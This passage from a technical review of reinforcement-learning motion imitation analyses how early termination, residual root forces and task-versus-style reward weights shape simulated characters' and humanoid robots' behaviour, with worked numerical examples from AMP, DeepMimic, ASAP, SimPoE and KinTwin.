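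Of the 20 motions, the front flip produced the largest error for both methods. AMP could still handle some acrobatics, since its error on the sideflip was lower than tracking's (0.124 m against 0.191 m).

Early termination may have made the shuffle more attractive. The paper doesn't give the style reward for shuffling or for an attempted flip, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose shuffling earns 0.3 per step, while an attempted flip earns 0.8 per step for 30 steps and then ends in a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 30 for shuffling indefinitely and about 21 for the failed flip. A character that could land and keep flipping would earn 80, but until it can land, each attempt lowers its return.

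Starting some episodes in mid-air evidently didn't solve the problem, possibly because AMP doesn't synchronize the policy with a reference clip. A tracking policy that lands a flip has to begin another when the clip repeats, or it loses reward at every step, whereas an AMP policy that starts in mid-air can land and then shuffle for the rest of the episode.

Motion trackers can prevent such behaviour by ending the episode when the pose strays too far from the clip. If the character is upright when the clip shows the body upside down, the episode ends, and the character can't earn more reward by standing safely. Peng and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly apply to AMP, because AMP doesn't match each moment to a particular frame of the clip. Comparing the character with the most similar frame would probably not help, since a shuffling character resembles the upright frames before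 and after the flip. Requiring the character to pass through all the frames in order would bring back the synchronization that AMP was designed to avoid.

### How ending an episode creates its own incentives

If every step earns the same reward r, an episode of T steps has

return = r + γr + … + γ^(T−1) r

return = r × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

The fraction grows with T, so a longer episode has a higher return when r is positive and a lower return when r is negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

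DeepMimic's kernels, AMP's style reward and GAIL's −log(1 − D) are never negative, so they all favour longer episodes. The reward log D, which can also be used with a GAIL discriminator, is always negative and favours ending the episode early.

Survival bias helps in walking, where staying upright is part of the task, but it does harm when success ends the episode. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step for natural movement and the episode ends when it touches a target. With a discount factor of 0.99, touching the target after 50 steps gives a return of about 20, while hovering beside it indefinitely gives 50. Unless the task reward for touching the target adds more than the difference to the return, hovering is an exploit that a better training algorithm will find sooner.

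In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe this kind of bias in adversarial imitation. They say the bias can work well in some environments and lead to poor behaviour in others, and they trace it to the handling of absorbing states, which an episode enters when it ends and never leaves. Implementations usually stop adding rewards at that point, which amounts to giving a reward of zero forever. Zero is the worst possible reward if all other rewards are positive and the best if they are all negative.

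The effect of this hidden zero becomes clear if the absorbing state gets a reward of its own, rₐ. The return is then

return = r × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + rₐ × γ^T/(1 − γ)

If rₐ equals r, this reduces to r/(1 − γ), and the episode's length no longer matters. The policy's bias therefore comes from the difference between the reward for continuing and the reward for having stopped.

Kostrikov and colleagues designed their reward to be unbiased so that one algorithm could handle many problems without adjustment for each. Their method also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average. They attribute this reduction to off-policy learning, which reuses old experience, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of removing the bias.

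*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that rewards which can take either sign are unbiased and can overcome both effects. One such reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is −2.2 at D = 0.1, 0 at D = 0.5 and 2.2 at D = 0.9. Although the formula is unbiased, the rewards a policy receives may not be at every stage of training. Early on, the discriminator may output a D well below 0.5 for nearly everything the policy does. Almost every step then has a negative reward, so the policy can get a higher total reward by falling early and ending the episode. The sprinting humanoid discussed earlier had this problem, although its discriminator could also give scores of either sign.

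Tracking rewards can turn negative too, because designers add penalties for effort, foot slip and abrupt actions. A penalty for termination counteracts the incentive to fall. If each further step has a reward of −c and the discount factor is γ, continuing forever gives a return of −c/(1 − γ), while falling incurs the termination penalty P once. Falling then gives a higher return only if c is greater than P × (1 − γ). With P = 200 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 2 per step.

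### When the penalty for falling discourages jumping

A large termination penalty can also make a policy too cautious. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate agile movements from videos, including a celebratory jump with a half-turn in the air. They report that a policy learning to jump often fails early in training and ends up staying on the ground to avoid landing penalties.

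Their reward has a termination weight of −200. The weights of its tracking terms add up to 7.45, so if each term has a maximum of 1, the penalty for ending an episode cancels the reward from about 27 steps of perfect tracking. The penalty matters most when the policy is still poor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that earns 1 per step loses 100 in future return when it falls, and the penalty triples that loss. A perfect tracker would lose 745, and the penalty would increase that loss by only 27 per cent.

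Suppose that a successful jump earns 150 more than standing still through the same part of the clip. If the policy lands with probability q, a jump gains 150q on average and loses 200(1 − q) in penalties. Jumping therefore earns more than standing still only if q is above 57 per cent, and counting the reward lost after a fall would raise that threshold. Standing still is then a local optimum, because a reliable jump earns more but early attempts earn less.

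Gao and colleagues address this with a curriculum for the error tolerance. At first, an episode ends only when the robot strays 1.5 m from the reference motion. The limit then tightens gradually to 0.3 m, so the policy can learn basic balance before it has to follow the clip closely.

One of their motions, a sideways jump of 1.3 m, shows the effect of the change. A robot that stays in place never reaches the initial limit, so it can keep practising. Under the final limit, its episode ends soon after the reference has moved 30 cm away, so standing still now brings the penalty too. The curriculum thus removes this local optimum only after the robot has had time to practise. It may not work for a low vertical jump, because a robot that stays on the ground while the reference rises 20 cm remains within the final limit.

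### Thresholds in recent humanoid trackers

Later trackers for the same robot define failure differently. *UniTracker* (Yin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy on more than 8,100 motions. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a tracker on 46 boxing clips, about 14 minutes in total, as the basis for robots that box each other.

| Tracker | An episode ends when | Termination penalty | Steps of perfect tracking it cancels |
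|---|---|---|---|
| *ASAP* | The robot is 1.5 m from the reference, later 0.3 m | 200 | 27 |
| *UniTracker* | Body parts are more than 0.5 m off on average, or the robot tilts too far | 200 | 31 |
| *RoboStriker* | The base is 0.25 m off in height or 0.8 radians in orientation, or an ankle or wrist is 0.25 m off in height | None listed | Not applicable |

A 0.5 m limit on average error mainly catches falls and drift. Like the limit in *UniExo*, it can miss a single neglected arm. *RoboStriker* checks each wrist and ankle separately, but only for height. A straight punch moves the fist mostly forward, so a robot could keep its fist in a guard position, stay within 25 cm of the right height, and never throw the punch. Both systems rely on the tracking reward to correct such errors, but that reward can miss errors too.

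Differences in the tilt rules affect which clips a policy can learn. *UniTracker* ends an episode when the projection of gravity onto the robot's forward or sideways axis exceeds 0.8, a tilt of about 53 degrees. If this refers to the robot's own tilt, as the wording suggests, even a perfectly tracked cartwheel would end the episode. *RoboStriker* sets its limit at 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, but apparently measures tilt relative to the reference, so the robot may lean as far as the clip does.

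*UniTracker* also has a curriculum, but it phases in the penalties and smoothness terms instead of tightening the error limit. If those penalties include the one for termination, a policy that falls early in training loses little beyond the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. *ASAP*'s loose initial limit makes termination less likely at first. Both approaches should encourage a policy to attempt a difficult jump.

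The results of these trackers can't show which threshold is best, because the systems use different clips and rewards. DeepMimic's ablation only compares having a termination rule with having none. Training curves are also unreliable, because a strict limit removes the worst steps from the data, so the average reward per step can rise even if the policy hasn't improved. A fair comparison would test all the policies under the same limit, or without one, as DeepMimic did.

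### Starting from states the policy could not reach

With reference state initialization, a policy can do well in training without being able to perform the whole motion. DeepMimic's backflip clip lasts 1.75 seconds, so if the take-off comes at 0.6 seconds, about two thirds of the episodes start after it. A policy that lands well but never jumps would succeed in most episodes. Tests therefore have to start where the character would start in use, which for a real robot can't be in mid-air.

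Gao and colleagues nevertheless found random starts important. When every episode began at the start of the clip, their policies failed because they had to learn the early phases before they could train on the landing. With random starts, a policy can learn several phases in parallel, although it still has to connect them.

Some starting states may be out of reach for the robot even after training. A person who jumps 40 cm high leaves the ground at 2.8 m/s. A robot that can take off at only 2 m/s can jump no higher than about 20 cm. Starting episodes at the top of the person's jump would train the robot to land from a height it can't reach. This may make its landings more robust, but it can't increase the robot's takeoff speed beyond what its motors allow.

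### Starting from physically invalid frames

A reference frame may also be impossible for any body with the character's shape and weight. AMP notes that the transitions in human recordings may not be physically consistent for the simulated character. The policy cannot match such a frame perfectly, so it cannot earn the full imitation reward. If an episode starts at that frame, the simulator has to continue from an impossible state.

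If the feet float 5 cm above the floor in the reference pose, the character drops for about 0.1 seconds and lands at 1 m/s before it can do anything useful. If a leg overlaps the floor or the other leg, the simulator pushes the two apart, possibly hard enough to throw the character off balance. Velocity errors are harder to see. When software calculates velocity from the difference between frames, a waist angle that jumps half a radian in a thirtieth of a second gives a starting speed of 15 radians per second.

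These starts waste training, but the policy can't exploit them because it can't choose where an episode begins. If a hand starts below the floor and the rule allows only the feet to touch the ground, the episode ends immediately, whatever the policy does. The policy then learns nothing about which action was better, and a sampling scheme that favours failures will keep returning to the same frame.

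Recent trackers are trained on filtered motion clips. Gao and colleagues reconstructed body motion from video, had an existing physics-based controller, MaskedMimic, imitate each motion in simulation, and kept only the motions it imitated successfully. *UniTracker* excluded recordings of people interacting with objects, since a person recorded sitting on a chair has no support when the simulation has no chair. It also dropped clips shorter than ten frames and applied the filter from Perpetual Humanoid Control to the rest, which left 8,179 motions.

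Both projects filtered the human motions before retargeting them to the robot. Retargeting can introduce new faults, such as feet below the floor or sudden jumps in a joint angle, and the faulty frames remain among the starting states. Designers can catch them by running the robot's simulator for a few steps from each retargeted frame and discarding frames that produce large contact forces or immediate termination.

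## Non-physical forces applied at the root

Filtering removes clips that the simulated body can't perform, but those may be the clips a researcher most wants to study. Another option is to let the policy apply a force to the pelvis that doesn't come from a motor or contact with the ground. The policy can then follow motions it otherwise couldn't, but it may also rely on the force and never learn to balance.

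### Why a body may be unable to copy a clip

Only gravity and contact forces can change a character's total momentum. Joint motors can't do this because each one acts in opposite directions on the two body parts it connects, such as the thigh and the shin at the knee. To shift its weight to the left, a character has to push the ground to the right. It can do this only while a foot is on the ground, and only as hard as friction allows.

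People are under the same constraint, but their bodies differ from the simulated one. Yuan and Kitani (2020), in *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis*, built a humanoid with 20 rigid links from one person's skeleton and trained it on recordings of various people. Suppose a dancer balances on one foot with her centre of mass 2 cm inside its edge. If the humanoid's raised arm is heavier than hers, the same pose might put its centre of mass 1 cm outside the edge, and it would fall. Yuan and Kitani call this problem dynamics mismatch.

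Other clips record a person's motion but not what supported them. In *KinTwin*, some people use canes or rolling walkers, sit on chairs or get help from a therapist. Small measurement errors matter too, because a toe recorded below the floor can trip the simulated body.

### Residual Force Control

Yuan and Kitani's method, Residual Force Control, adds a term to the equation of motion that the simulator solves:

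inertia × acceleration + velocity effects + gravity = motor torques + contact forces + residual forces

Each term has one entry for every way the body can move. The motor torques are zero in the six entries for the pelvis's position and orientation, so without the new term, only contact forces can balance those entries.

In the explicit version, the policy chooses a force, a torque and a point of application for each of several body parts. The software multiplies the force and torque by the transpose of a matrix that describes how the chosen point moves when each joint moves, to get their effect on the whole body. The designer has to decide which body parts get a force.

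The implicit version avoids that decision. The policy directly outputs the total force and torque on the pelvis, which adds only six numbers to the action, three for each. Yuan and Kitani leave out the effect on the other joints because the motors can already supply those torques.

An extra reward encourages the policy to use the force sparingly. In the implicit version,

reward = imitation reward + 0.1 × exp(−‖η‖²)

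where η is the list of six numbers. The explicit version sums the squared forces in the same way and adds a penalty for applying a force far from the body part's own origin.

Yuan and Kitani compared both versions with DeepMimic's method on eight clips: three of ballet, and one each of a backflip, a cartwheel, a jump kick, a side flip and a handspring. The methods were identical apart from the residual force and its reward. Over three training runs per clip, both versions learned faster than DeepMimic and reached a higher imitation return on every clip. Both also reproduced the ballet, which DeepMimic failed to do.

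Yuan and Kitani attribute the failure to dynamics mismatch, but the comparison doesn't show whether the motions were impossible without an outside force or only difficult, because the force helps in both cases. DeepMimic's original humanoid had learned a backflip and a sideflip without one, so the force may only have made the acrobatic clips easier to learn. The learning curves also leave out the reward for keeping the forces small, and Yuan and Kitani don't report how large the forces were.

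The benefit was smaller in a second experiment on everyday motion, where the policy followed motions that another network predicted from a large collection of recordings. Removing the residual force raised the average pose error over two seconds from 2.50 to 2.61. With the force, the humanoid could also sit down even though the simulation had no chair.

### The price of being held up

The reward for keeping forces small is an exponential kernel with a weight of 0.1, so a policy loses at most 0.1 per step however large the forces are, compared with the 1 per step it earns for perfect imitation.

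The table shows the root torque needed to support a 70 kg body that is tipping sideways over one foot. To hold the body still, the torque must equal the body's weight times the horizontal distance from the foot to the centre of mass. The network's outputs are multiplied by 100 before they reach the simulator, and the table assumes that the kernel uses the smaller numbers.

| Centre of mass beside the foot by | Root torque needed | Reward lost per step |
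|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 34 Nm | 0.011 |
| 10 cm | 69 Nm | 0.038 |
| 20 cm | 137 Nm | 0.085 |
| 40 cm | 275 Nm | 0.100 |

If the kernel uses the larger numbers instead, even a force of a few newtons lowers the reward by nearly the full 0.1, and a stronger force lowers it hardly any further.

For comparison, the centre-of-mass term that Yuan and Kitani used for short clips reduces the reward by 0.063 per step when the centre of mass is 10 cm from its position in the clip. A policy can therefore increase its total reward by accepting the penalty for the torque that keeps the body in place.

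The risk of falling makes support even more attractive because, as with DeepMimic's hands-and-feet term, a policy gains by giving up the reward for keeping forces small if this prevents enough falls. With the weight of 0.1 and the discount factor of 0.95 that Yuan and Kitani used, the policy breaks even when balancing without the force adds a 0.53 per cent risk of falling per step, or about 15 per cent per second. Above that, leaning on the force is an exploit, but the tracking error is low in either case.

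### How much SimPoE relied on the root

*ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) measured how a policy uses such a force in SimPoE, a 2021 controller that recovers a person's movement from video by having a simulated body follow it. SimPoE adjusts the stiffness of its joints and applies an implicit residual force to the pelvis. Its code isn't public, so Jammot and Özdil rebuilt it from the SimPoE paper and filled gaps with details from related controllers.

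The training data came from recordings of 129 people who walked, ran, stood, jumped or made other movements on force plates. The data excluded trials with walking poles, chairs or other unmeasured support, so the root force did not have to replace support from an object missing in the simulation. The simulated bodies had no arms, however, so there was still some mismatch with the people recorded.

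The table shows results on new clips of people from the training set. Each share is the proportion of the force on the body in a given direction that came from the root.

| Activity | Average sideways root force (% of body weight) | Sideways share (%) | Fore-aft share (%) | Vertical share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 16.7 | 64 | 57 | 8 |
| Running | 19.1 | 76 | 69 | 11 |
| Standing | 7.8 | 86 | 46 | 1 |
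| Lateral movements | 13.0 | 51 | 51 | 12 |
| Flexion | 15.9 | 71 | 51 | 6 |
| Jumping | 13.0 | 63 | 56 | 9 |

The force mainly kept the body from tipping over. It didn't carry the body's weight, because its upward and downward pushes cancelled to within 1.5 per cent of body weight on average. In walking, the root torque about the fore-aft axis averaged 0.64 Nm per kilogram, enough to hold up a body whose centre of mass was 6.5 cm to the side of its supporting foot (0.64 divided by gravitational acceleration).

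The clearest evidence comes from moments when both feet are off the ground and a real person could push only against the air. SimPoE's root force exceeded 10 per cent of body weight, or its torque exceeded 1 Nm per kilogram, in 99 per cent of airborne frames in running and 97 per cent in jumping.

Joint angles alone would not have revealed SimPoE's reliance on root forces. During standing, the root supplied 86 per cent of SimPoE's sideways force, but its joint-angle error was no larger than that of the researchers' own controller, ImpedanceMimic, when both used the same type of joint control. The sideways forces under SimPoE's feet had a correlation of 0.52 with the force-plate measurements, compared with 0.82 for ImpedanceMimic.

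Jammot and Özdil also tested SimPoE without the root force. The table gives the average percentage of an episode that each controller completed before early termination. ImpedanceMimic has no root force and learns a separate stiffness and damping for each joint.

| Test | SimPoE | SimPoE without root force | ImpedanceMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clips, familiar people | 96.4 | 84.8 | 96.9 |
| New people | 96.2 | 79.6 | 98.1 |
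| An activity left out of training | 93.0 | 55.8 | 89.6 |

When walking was the activity left out, SimPoE completed only 27.1 per cent without the non-physical root force. This drop measures the policy's dependence on the force if the policy had trained with it and then lost it. If the policy had trained without the force from the start, the drop instead measures how much harder the task became.

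ImpedanceMimic's results suggest that most of these motions are possible without outside support. The comparison isn't quite even because the two controllers in the table calculate joint torques differently. With SimPoE's type of calculation, ImpedanceMimic completed 93.8, 94.9 and 83.5 per cent of the motions in the three tests, less than SimPoE with its root force in each.

These figures describe a reconstruction of SimPoE, with a new body and a new reward, by researchers who were promoting a rival controller. The reward terms they list include no direct penalty on the root force, and a policy trained with such a penalty might use the root force less. However, the reward did compare the forces under the feet with force-plate measurements. If a body follows the recorded motion exactly, any root force makes the total force under its feet wrong by the same amount. The policy therefore had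 some reason to avoid the root force but still used it heavily.

It is hard to say whether SimPoE's reliance on the root force was an exploit. ImpedanceMimic trained on the same reward and matched both the joint angles and the vertical foot forces better, so relying on the root force probably wasn't the behaviour with the highest return possible on these bodies. But SimPoE applies one stiffness adjustment to all its joints at once and makes a third as many decisions per second as ImpedanceMimic, so using the root force may well have earned the highest return available to it.

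### Standing in for a walker or a therapist

A root force is easier to justify when something outside the body, such as a cane, helped hold the person up. *KinTwin* uses one for this reason. Its dataset covers 467 people, most of them with movement impairments, and its purpose is to estimate the forces behind their movements. If a patient leaned on a cane, a policy without a root force would have to change the recorded movement to one that is possible without the cane.

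*KinTwin* compares policies trained with and without the force, testing both on 397 trials from people who weren't in the training data. A trial failed if the pelvis dropped below 0.3 m. The last three rows use 79 trials on a walkway that detected footsteps.

| Measure | With root force | Without root force |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trials (%) | 3.8 | 61.2 |
| Horizontal pelvis error (mm) | 42 | 430 |
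| Joint-angle error (degrees) | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| Stride length error (mm) | 20 | 179 |
| Error in the time a foot lands (ms) | 80 | 185 |
| Error in the time a foot lifts off (ms) | 71 | 41 |

Many of the failures were unavoidable because the motions involved sitting on a chair that was missing. The policy without the force was also still improving when training stopped, so the table probably overstates its disadvantage. Its average joint-angle error was still only 1.5 degrees, so the root force evidently helped more with balance and position than with joint angles.

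The root force didn't solve every case. In three of the 15 failures, the simulated body of a child leaning far forward on a rolling walker tripped. Several other failures involved a wheelchair user, whom the force didn't reliably keep in the air.

*KinTwin* penalizes the squared size of the root force, so the cost keeps rising as the force grows, unlike in Yuan and Kitani's reward. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward large forces. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the term as a penalty.)

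A force at the pelvis is still a poor substitute for a cane. If a patient puts 15 per cent of their weight on a cane, that load passes through the hand, elbow and shoulder. A root force can support the same weight at the pelvis while the simulated arm carries no load, so the estimated arm torques would be wrong even if the leg torques were right. The explicit version could apply the force at the hand instead.

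The policy can also use the root force when the patient had no help. Nothing in the reward distinguishes a therapist's support from a push that merely makes balancing easier, and *KinTwin* acknowledges that the force makes learning substantially easier. One check would be to measure the root force the policy uses when it imitates people who walk unaided. The force should be close to zero, because they received no support.

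Non-physical root forces matter less in animation, where a pirouette can look convincing even if an invisible force holds the dancer up. Yuan and Kitani recommend their method, in its current form, only for simulation. A motion that depends on such a force would be useless as a plan for a robot and would give a misleading estimate of the load on a patient's knee.

### Tracking large datasets without the force

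Perpetual Humanoid Control (PHC) shows that a policy can follow a large collection of motions without a root force. Jammot and Özdil quote published results in which the policy succeeded on 98.9 per cent of 11,313 training motions and 96.4 per cent of 140 test motions. The earlier Universal Humanoid Controller jittered when it had to balance without a root force.

PHC's success rates cover only motions that passed a filter, so they don't show how it would handle a recording of someone leaning on a walker. They also depend on how success is defined. *CLoSD* (2024), which uses PHC to carry out motions that another network plans, describes a success as a motion in which no joint is ever more than 0.5 m from the reference. Jammot and Özdil instead apply the 0.5 m limit to the average over the body, which is easier to meet. Both limits are loose, although the average joint-position error on successful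 motions was only about 4 to 5 cm.

A policy doesn't seem to need PHC's staged training of several networks to balance without help. *CLoSD* reports that a single network reaches a comparable success rate if it trains longer. Jammot and Özdil's single-network version succeeded on 92.2 per cent of the test motions after training on about a third of the data.

A policy without a root force can also transfer more directly to a robot. Jammot and Özdil ran ImpedanceMimic on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid without retraining, and it completed 82.1 per cent of an episode on average, compared with 56.9 per cent for a version with fixed joint stiffness. They haven't tested it on the real robot, where motor delays and joint friction could reduce the figure.

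### Fading the force out

A designer could use the root force early in training and then gradually remove it. The policy would first learn how to move the limbs while the force keeps the body upright, and then learn to balance as the force shrinks. Yuan and Kitani suggest this as a warm-up for robot policies, but they didn't test it.

The simplest schedule multiplies the policy's root force by a factor that falls from 1 to 0. Once the factor reaches 0, the policy can no longer use the force to earn reward.

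Raising the penalty is less reliable. Increasing the weight of the reward for small forces from 0.1 to 1 raises the break-even risk of falling from 0.53 to 5.3 per cent per step. A policy that would fall more often than that without the force still gains by using it, and most policies early in training would fall that often. A penalty that grows with the square of the force discourages large pushes more strongly but may leave small ones in place.

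If the schedule removes the support too quickly, the policy starts falling before it has learned to place its feet. If the support stays too long, the policy may settle into a gait that depends on it, such as leaning into turns further than its feet can support. The designer can wait to reduce the factor until the policy completes most of its episodes at the current level. *ASAP* also starts with an easier version of the task, but it gradually tightens a limit on position error relative to the clip instead of changing the forces on the body.

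Fading can also help identify infeasible clips. If a policy manages a clip with 30 per cent of the original support but always fails at 20 per cent, no matter how long it trains, the body may be unable to perform that motion. The designer can then correct the clip, model the missing chair or change the body. Yuan and Kitani suggest using the size of the residual force to guide the design of the simulated body.

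## Balancing task reward against style reward

Yuan and Kitani's humanoid could give up a small reward for keeping root forces low and earn a larger one for imitation. Two rewards also compete when a policy has a job to do as well as a style to imitate. In AMP, Peng and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

reward = w_task × task reward + w_style × style reward

### What the weights decide

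Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and AMP gives each a weight of 0.5. A policy therefore receives 0.5 per step if it does the task perfectly in no recognizable style, or if it matches the style perfectly but ignores the task. The table compares these weights with a pair that favours style.

| Policy | Task reward | Style reward | Total, equal weights | Total, 0.35 task and 0.65 style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
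| Does the task without the style | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Has the style but ignores the task | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Does both moderately | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Does both well | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The last policy earns the most with either pair of weights. But if the body can't score well on both task and style, no pair of weights makes the moderate policy the best of the remaining three, because at least one of the two one-sided policies earns 0.5 or more whenever the weights add up to 1.

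The first two rows no longer tie once the discriminator is retrained. Under an ideal discriminator, a perfect imitator's style reward settles at 0.75, so a policy that only imitates would earn 0.375 in total. A policy that only does the task would still earn 0.5, because the task reward has a fixed formula.

The totals determine which policy is best, but training follows small improvements. In AMP's heading task, the character has to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 m/s, and the reward is

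task reward = exp(−0.25 × (target speed − actual speed)²)

| Target speed (m/s) | Task reward for standing still | Gain from moving at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

Raising the discriminator's score from −1 to −0.9 adds 0.0975 to the style reward. With equal weights, that is about 2.6 times the task reward gained by starting to move when the target is 1 m/s, and about 180 times when it is 5 m/s. A policy with a fast target would therefore learn to resemble the clips long before it learned to move fast.

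Changing the weights has a limited effect on this imbalance. Raising the task weight to 0.65 and lowering the style weight to 0.35 makes the task's gain 1.9 times larger relative to the style's. Lowering the 0.25 in the kernel to 0.05 makes the gain at 5 m/s about 27 times larger. If a policy ignores its task, the designer should therefore check the shape of the task reward as well as its weight.

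### What the data allow

AMP's results show how much the dataset affects task performance when the weights stay the same. The returns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Motion data | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, 1 to 5 m/s | Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Heading, 1 to 5 m/s | Walking only | 0.46 |
| Heading, 1 to 5 m/s | Running only | 0.63 |
| Dribbling a ball | Walking, jogging and running | 0.78 |
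| Dribbling a ball | Zombie walk | 0.60 |
| Crossing stepping stones | Jumps | 0.56 |
| Crossing stepping stones | Cartwheels | 0.43 |

If target speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 5 m/s, the heading reward formula gives an average of 0.44 to a character that always moves at 1 m/s. The policy trained on walking clips, at 0.46, therefore did hardly better than one that ignored the commanded speed. The zombie and stealthy styles' heading returns of 0.94 and 0.89 aren't comparable with the others, because their target speed was fixed at 1 m/s, where standing still already earns 0.78.

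More weight on the task might have made the walking-only policy faster, but it couldn't have taught the policy to run naturally. With a target of 4.5 m/s, walking at 1 m/s in perfect style earns about 0.02 from the task and 0.375 from the style, or 0.40 in total. Running at the target speed earns 0.50 even if the discriminator completely rejects the style. The body can run that fast, since it did so when the data included running. By this estimate, walking was a local optimum for fast targets, although the two totals would be almost equal if the discriminator gave walking nearly the full style reward.

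If the policy escaped this local optimum, the walking clips would give it no example of running, so it could adopt the kind of gait that a reward for speed alone produces. The weight only determines whether the character walks too slowly or runs without guidance. To get a natural run, the designer has to add running clips.

When the motion data suit the task, the style reward seems to reduce task performance very little. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with policies trained on the task reward alone, without motion data. AMP reached comparable task returns with much more lifelike movement.

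### Walking and waving at once

A harder test requires two skills at the same time. The character has to follow a heading while holding its right hand at a target height. The task reward gives half its weight to each goal, and the waving half is

waving reward = exp(−16 × (hand height − target height)²)

The reward is 0.37 when the hand is 25 cm from its target height. Peng and colleagues trained policies on waving clips alone, walking clips alone, and both together, and tested each policy for 100 episodes.

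| Motion data | Heading return | Waving return | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waving only (52 seconds) | 0.683 | 0.949 | 0.816 |
| Walking only (230 seconds) | 0.945 | 0.306 | 0.626 |
| Both (281 seconds) | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.888 |

The policy trained on waving clips followed the heading with a clumsy shuffle, and the one trained on walking clips mostly did not wave. The waving data contained no walking, so the discriminator had no examples of a good gait. The shuffle is easy to miss in the returns because the average of 0.816 looks respectable.

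The policy trained on both kinds of clip did each task slightly worse than the specialist but had the best average. No clip showed a person walking and waving together, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected the combination. The policy evidently learned it anyway, perhaps because the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator's scores from falling steeply near the recorded motions. The movement was still sometimes unnatural, especially at high target heights.

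### The robot dog's speed and energy use

Escontrela and colleagues trained a robot dog on 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd motion, with a weight of 0.65 on the style reward and 0.35 on the task reward. The clips include pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. The table compares the resulting policy in simulation with one trained with 13 hand-designed style terms and one trained on the task alone.

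| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, AMP | Speed, hand-designed | Speed, task only | Cost of transport, AMP | Cost of transport, hand-designed | Cost of transport, task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

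AMP outperformed the hand-designed reward in this comparison. Both policies missed the commanded speed by 0.06 m/s on average, with the AMP policy too slow and the other too fast, but the AMP policy's cost of transport was 21 to 32 per cent lower.

With these weights, a small rise in the style reward can offset AMP's speed error. The task reward for speed is proportional to exp(−error), where the error is not squared. At a command of 1.2 m/s, AMP's error of 0.09 m/s reduces that reward by about 9 per cent. If the speed term has a weight of 1 within the task reward, the weighted loss is 0.03, and a rise of 0.046 in the style reward offsets it. With equal weights, the style reward would have to rise by 0.086.

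On the real robot, the AMP policy changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, and it steered through a course with sharp turns. These tests show that the chosen balance works on hardware, but the study tested only one pair of weights. Its main numerical measure of movement quality is the cost of transport, which can't replace a measure of style because a robot could move efficiently without looking like a dog.

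### Multiplying the rewards or requiring a minimum

A designer can multiply the task and style rewards instead of adding them. Both one-sided policies in the first table then earn 0, while the moderate one earns 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20. The moderate policy becomes the best choice if the body can't score well on both rewards at once.

Multiplying the task reward by the style reward, like multiplying tracking terms, gives a weak signal early in training. If the style discriminator saturates and gives every movement a style reward of 0, the product is always 0, and the policy can learn neither the task nor the style.

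Another option is to treat style as a constraint. The policy then maximizes the task reward while keeping its average style reward above a chosen minimum c. A common way to do this is to train on

reward = task reward + λ × style reward

and to adjust λ after each round:

new λ = the larger of 0 and [λ + step size × (c − average style reward)]

If the style is too poor, the style weight λ rises. Once the style is good enough, λ falls and the task reward has more influence on the policy. The designer chooses an acceptable level of style instead of the relative weight of style and task.

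An AMP discriminator makes that level hard to choose because the scale of its reward changes during training. If the designer sets c at 0.8, even a perfect imitator will eventually fall short, because its style reward settles at 0.75. λ then grows without limit and the policy stops performing the task. With a lower c, λ can still rise while the gait stays the same, because the discriminator has become better at recognizing the policy's motion. A fixed measure of style would avoid both problems. The designer could also require a minimum task reward and improve the style as far as that allows.

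AMP, Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog and *DAMP* all use weighted sums, so their results don't show whether products or constraints would work better.

### Separate critics and separate discriminators

In *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023) balance the policy's updates instead of its rewards. Their simulated humanoid combines motions from different sources, such as walking with the legs and greeting with the arms, while also pursuing tasks. Each body part's motion and each task has its own critic, so a policy with two body parts and two tasks needs four critics.

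Each critic provides an advantage, which measures how much better an action did than predicted. The software standardizes the advantages for each goal over the batch of training data:

standardized advantage = (advantage − batch average)/batch standard deviation

Xu and colleagues divide each reward's advantages by their standard deviation, add the results with fixed weights, and train the policy on the sum. Multiplying one reward by ten does not change the sum, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. They report that equal weights work well in most cases. They also use PopArt to rescale the returns that each critic predicts, and find that this improves the policy.

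Standardizing effectively divides each goal's weight by the spread of its advantages. That spread changes from batch to batch, so the policy no longer maximizes a fixed total reward. This makes it harder to tell exploits from local optima by comparing returns, because the standardized updates may balance at a motion with a lower combined return than the intended one.

The method also addresses the difficulty in AMP's walk-and-wave test. Xu and colleagues give each group of body parts its own discriminators, which receive only that group's motion. The legs can then match walking clips while an arm matches waving clips, even though no clip shows both. But separate discriminators don't check whether the arms and legs are coordinated, so a character that swings the arm and leg on the same side together could satisfy both sets. The researchers suggest also including one leg in the upper-body group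 so that its discriminators can detect the mismatch.

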